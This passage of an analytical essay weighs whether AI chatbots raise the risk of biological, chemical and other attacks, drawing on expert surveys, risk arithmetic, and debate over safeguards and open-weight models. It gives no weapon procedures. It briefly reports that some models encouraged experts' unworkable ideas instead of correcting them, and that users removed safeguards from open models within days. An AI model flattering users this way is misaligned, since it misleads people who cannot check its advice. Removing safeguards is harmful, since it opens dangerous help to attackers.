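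GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, reports that analysts have similar concerns. They think chatbots can help users combine scattered public information into a plan, check whether it is feasible and feel more confident about the steps. That confidence could lead to more attempts even if it did not make them more likely to succeed. In news coverage that GNET discusses, experts caution that complex biological weapons still require specialised knowledge, controlled materials and repeated practice.

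Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argue that this need for practice is a much weaker barrier than most safety assessments assume. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a detailed account of their paper, they divide tacit knowledge into separate capabilities, each of which someone could describe in words. A model that has the description could then teach the capability. Brent and McKelvey talked with three models from 2024 and judged that all three gave accurate guidance on producing a live virus.

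Brent and McKelvey's main human example is Anders Breivik, who built his Oslo bomb without scientific training. He chose among alternative methods, got what he needed, and repeatedly solved problems that his instructions did not cover. They consider his work more complex than the laboratory procedures that scientists use with animal viruses.

Even if they are right about the complexity, biology can be harder for a beginner in another way. Olvera explains that a trace of contamination usually doesn't matter in chemistry, but a single stray bacterium can multiply and overwhelm a culture within hours. A novice's cultures might fail for weeks before he understood why, if he ever did, whereas Breivik at least knew when a step had failed.

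His case better supports a narrower claim, that help with solving problems matters. A good chatbot might have cut the three days he spent stuck on one step to an hour, but it would not have supplied his money, his farm or his months of free time.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects that someone who needs a model's help usually can't tell when its advice is wrong. The magazine article *Bio hazards* (2026) calls this the "fundamental paradox of uplift". Active Site's laboratory trial gives the claim some support, since many novices used wrong materials that the AI had suggested. *Bio hazards* also reports that when experts proposed unworkable ideas to Anthropic's models, the models often encouraged them instead of suggesting alternatives.

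How much this protects us depends on how often the advice is wrong. Suppose a procedure has 40 steps, a single piece of bad advice ruins the attempt, and the user never notices the mistake. If the advice has a 95% chance of being right at each step, 13% of attempts avoid a fatal error, compared with 67% if the chance is 99%. Better models therefore give the most help to people who can't check the answers. Joe Torres, who worked on the Active Site trial, told the magazine that newer models seem less likely to invent plausible but wrong answers. The group has scheduled a follow-up trial for late 2026.

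Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's second objection would hold even if the advice improved. At Stepnogorsk, the written protocols were not enough without an experienced team. She adds that a biological agent must get through several later stages, which call for different skills, before it becomes a weapon. Both the American and Soviet programmes had agents that failed partway through. She thinks most assessments stop at the first stage and so overstate the danger.

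This argument is convincing for weapons that someone has to produce in bulk, such as the anthrax at Stepnogorsk, but less so for a contagious virus, which spreads from person to person and so does not need a factory. The Soviet smallpox weapon was contagious and still had production trouble, but the military wanted large amounts of it.

Both sides rely heavily on cases from before AI. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants researchers to observe what scientists can do when they use AI. Such studies would also test Brent and McKelvey's claim, which so far rests on what models can describe.

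### Ability, discipline and motive

Breivik was unusual in being both murderous and patient. Amodei thinks the rarity of that combination has protected the world. Someone able to release a plague today is probably a highly trained biologist with a stable personality, a promising career and a lot to lose. People who want to kill strangers mostly lack the training and discipline. If AI supplied the skill, an angry loner could have an expert's abilities without the discipline and stability of the people who usually acquire them.

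The earlier illustration, with one attacker among 10,000 capable people and a hundred among a million, assumed that newcomers would be no more likely than trained people to want to attack. Amodei argues against that assumption. If one in 1,000 newcomers would attack instead of one in 10,000, the million would include about a thousand attackers.

Righetti's estimates suggest the opposite about motive. He imagines an AI model that enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and that also helps with planning. The table shows his central estimates before and after such a model. The last column gives the number of people who would try in a given year, per million able to succeed in the laboratory.

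| Group | Size | Able to make the virus | Would try, per million able |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with doctorates | 150,000 | 20%, rising to 40% | 0.3, unchanged |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1%, rising to 11% | 0.03, rising to 0.06 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1%, rising to 1% | 0.01, rising to 0.02 |

Here an able biologist is ten times as likely to try as an able graduate from another field. The two men may differ because Amodei is asking who wants to kill on a huge scale, while Righetti is asking who would try to do it with a virus, an idea more likely to occur to a biologist.

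Multiplying across each row gives the expected number of attempts by capable people. Trained biologists account for about half of these attempts before the change but only about a tenth after it, because there are so many more people in the other group. Amodei's conclusion can therefore hold even if experts are more likely to try, provided that AI makes a tenth of graduates capable, which is a larger effect than any trial has shown.

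There is also evidence that ability and violence can go together. Peter Bergen, writing for the Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy in September 2026, describes a study he co-wrote of 79 jihadists behind five major attacks. More than half had attended university, and most of those had studied a scientific or technical subject. Everyone who masterminded an attack had a degree. But an organised group can choose its most competent members for a big operation, so the study is weak evidence about people who act alone.

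### Would attackers want these weapons?

Amodei says the best objection, which he has rarely seen anyone raise, is that biological weapons may not appeal to the people who would gain most from AI's help. The attacker might catch the disease, couldn't easily choose the victims and wouldn't get to act out a military fantasy. The work would also take months, and many disturbed people would give up.

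Much in the record supports this objection. Bergen notes that the gunman who attacked a nightclub in Orlando, Florida, in 2016 had no training from a terrorist group and killed 49 people, about ten times as many as the anthrax letters did. A man with a truck killed 14 people in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025.

Organised groups have shown more interest in chemical weapons. According to Bergen, the Islamic State used chlorine devices dozens of times and made mustard gas between 2015 and 2017. At its height it ruled more people than live in New York City and had recruited tens of thousands of foreigners, yet its mustard gas was weaker than what armies used in the First World War. This is evidence that money, territory and recruits are not enough to make potent chemical weapons, but also that some groups will keep trying even when simpler weapons are available.

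Amodei replies that a lack of interest is "very flimsy protection". He argues that some terrorists are patient, as the 11 September hijackers were, and that a person who wants to kill as many people as possible has a reason to choose a virus. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as the means became widely available, but he is concerned about the total risk across millions of people and several years.

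Amodei has access to test results that outsiders lack, but he also runs a company that sells these models and presents itself as careful about safety. He says Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 suggested that AI might double or triple the likelihood of success in several areas. But the trials Anthropic has published measured scores on written plans, not success.

Overestimating the danger can also do harm. Bergen recalls that after 2001 American officials became preoccupied with the idea of terrorists armed with weapons of mass destruction, which helped lead the United States to invade Iraq. The invasion and the civil war that followed killed some 200,000 civilians. Bergen still takes the AI warnings more seriously, because they come from industry leaders rather than politicians. That seems a weak reason, since those leaders also have interests of their own.

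### How little a quiet record rules out

Thirty years without a mass-casualty biological attack sounds like strong evidence of safety. A short calculation shows how weak it is. Suppose such attacks happen independently at a constant average rate of *λ* a year. The chance of seeing none in *n* years is

$$P(\text{none}) = e^{-\lambda n}$$

To find the highest rate that the record doesn't rule out at 95% confidence, we set this chance to 5% and solve for *λ*:

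$$\lambda_{\max} = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Years without an attack | Highest rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 a year, or three every four years |
| 30 | 0.1 a year, or one a decade |
| 100 | 0.03 a year |
| 1,000 | 0.003 a year |

The web era rules out only rates above about 10% a year. OpenAI released ChatGPT four years ago, and four quiet years are too few to set a useful limit. The most capable models have been around for even less time.

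We also can't just add the AI years to the web years, because the calculation assumes a constant rate, which AI might change. Righetti cites a similar warning from JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, that we can learn little about the accuracy of predictions of rare events by checking them against the past.

A period without attacks barely helps us distinguish between risks that should lead to very different policies. If the risk is 0.3% a year, the chance of thirty years without an attack is 91%. If the risk is 1.5% a year, five times as high, the chance is still 64%. Anyone who was undecided between those two figures should still be close to undecided after thirty years without an attack.

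The record is even less reassuring about epidemics that people cause, whether deliberately or by accident. If Covid-19 began with a laboratory leak, that record already includes a pandemic.

### What experts expect

Because the internet's record provides so little evidence about AI's effect, researchers have asked specialists for estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

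Over ten years, those yearly chances come to about 3% and 14%. By the 1/*q* rule, easing one step can raise the chance fivefold only if at most one in five people could pass that step before. The experts' answers therefore fit the view that the main barrier is skill rather than access to papers.

Most of the experts did not expect AI to reach that level on the test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025. Taken literally, the survey implies that the current risk is near the higher figure. However, the Active Site trial, which used models from mid-2025, found that they gave at most modest help in the laboratory. The test may be a poorer sign of danger than the experts assumed.

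Righetti's own model covers only epidemics that are caused by lone attackers or very small groups and kill more than 10,000 people. He puts the risk of such an epidemic at 0.15% a year, rising to 1.0% with the imagined AI model described above. His 90% range for the higher figure is 0.15% to 13%. His estimate of expected deaths rises from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Eleven reviewers gave somewhat lower estimates of the risk, with medians of 0.1% without the AI model and 0.6% with it.

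These estimates are informed guesses, and the two groups may share assumptions. The specialists in Lugar's survey were too pessimistic about attacks, while the biosecurity experts underestimated how fast AI would advance. Those errors would push an estimate of AI-assisted attacks in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a broader survey conducted in May and June of that year, covered harm of all kinds. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. They thought deliberate use of AI as a weapon was less likely. The history of bomb recipes therefore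 has little bearing on most of the harm they expect, because it would not come from a chatbot giving someone instructions.

### Safeguards, open weights and defence

Unlike the publisher of a bomb manual, an AI company can block requests and close accounts. Anthropic runs a separate program that detects and blocks answers about biological weapons. According to Amodei, the program accounts for close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models. He worries that competitors will drop such protections to save money, since nothing requires them to keep them.

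The experts in the first survey thought precautions could remove most of the added risk. Their median estimate of the annual risk rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. With precautions it fell to 0.4%, which removed almost nine-tenths of the increase. Under these precautions, leading models would have closed weights and resist attempts to bypass their safeguards, and the law would require companies selling synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

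Open-weight models do not meet the first of those conditions. Kapoor and colleagues note that, compared with closed models, more people can get them, modify them and run them on their own computers, and the developer can't monitor that use or withdraw the copies. Gopal and colleagues observed in 2023 that users had removed the safeguards from some models within days. The files for printed guns likewise stayed in circulation despite court orders, but they couldn't answer questions about what went wrong, as a model can.

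Screening DNA orders works regardless of which AI model the customer consulted, if any, because it targets materials, and advice alone cannot remove the need for them. US federal law did not require such screening when Amodei wrote in January 2026.

AI also helps defenders, more in some fields than in others. Software companies can use it to find flaws before attackers do, and can send a fix to millions of computers within hours. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be low, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change much. Amodei still has some hope that defence can keep up. Some forecasters in the 2026 survey disagreed, because old systems and human habits change slowly. The median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to rise from almost $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion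 in 2031 if AI progressed slowly, and to $70 billion if it progressed fast.

Amodei expects much less from defence in biology. An infection spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment all require organising large numbers of people quickly. AI may speed up vaccine design, but even if a vaccine took only a week to design, factories would still have to make it and clinics would have to administer it, and much of the damage could happen before then.

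### Where the comparison works and where it fails

The internet's record is a better guide to some harms than to others:

| Kind of harm | How well the record applies | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Knife and vehicle attacks | Well | Instructions add almost nothing |
| Nuclear weapons | Well | Advice cannot replace fissile material |
| Bombs | Fairly well | Recipes were already easy to find, but AI may help with mistakes |
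| Chemical weapons | Partly | Skill and materials both matter, and cases are few |
| Contagious biological weapons | Poorly | AI may ease the hardest step, and the record cannot limit rare events |
| Computer attacks | Poorly | AI can do the work itself |
| Fake sexual images | Poorly | AI supplies the finished product |

Bombings are the best test of the comparison between the internet and AI as AI spreads. The United States recorded 254 explosive bombings in 2025, so a doubling would probably be visible within a year or two, though a much smaller increase might not be. If the number of bombings stays low and the share of devices that work does not rise, that will be good evidence that AI's help in correcting mistakes matters little for bombs. It would be much weaker evidence about viruses, where failures are harder for a novice to notice and diagnose.

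For computer attacks, the release of working software such as Mirai is a better precedent, because copycats could run it without understanding it. An AI agent can also adapt the attack to each target. The wide spread of hacking manuals in the 1990s is weak evidence about the effects of either working software or AI agents.

The internet's record is a warning only about motive. Chatbots might make some people more willing to attack, as broadband and Facebook apparently did. A specialist quoted by Mother Jones (2026) describes "facilitated fixation", in which vulnerable people seek validation for their feelings and can now also plan an attack within minutes. Companies can design their chatbots to discourage such users, which nobody could do for the web as a whole. The broadband studies suggest that if companies fail, assaults, threats and arson would increase first, because they take little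 skill.
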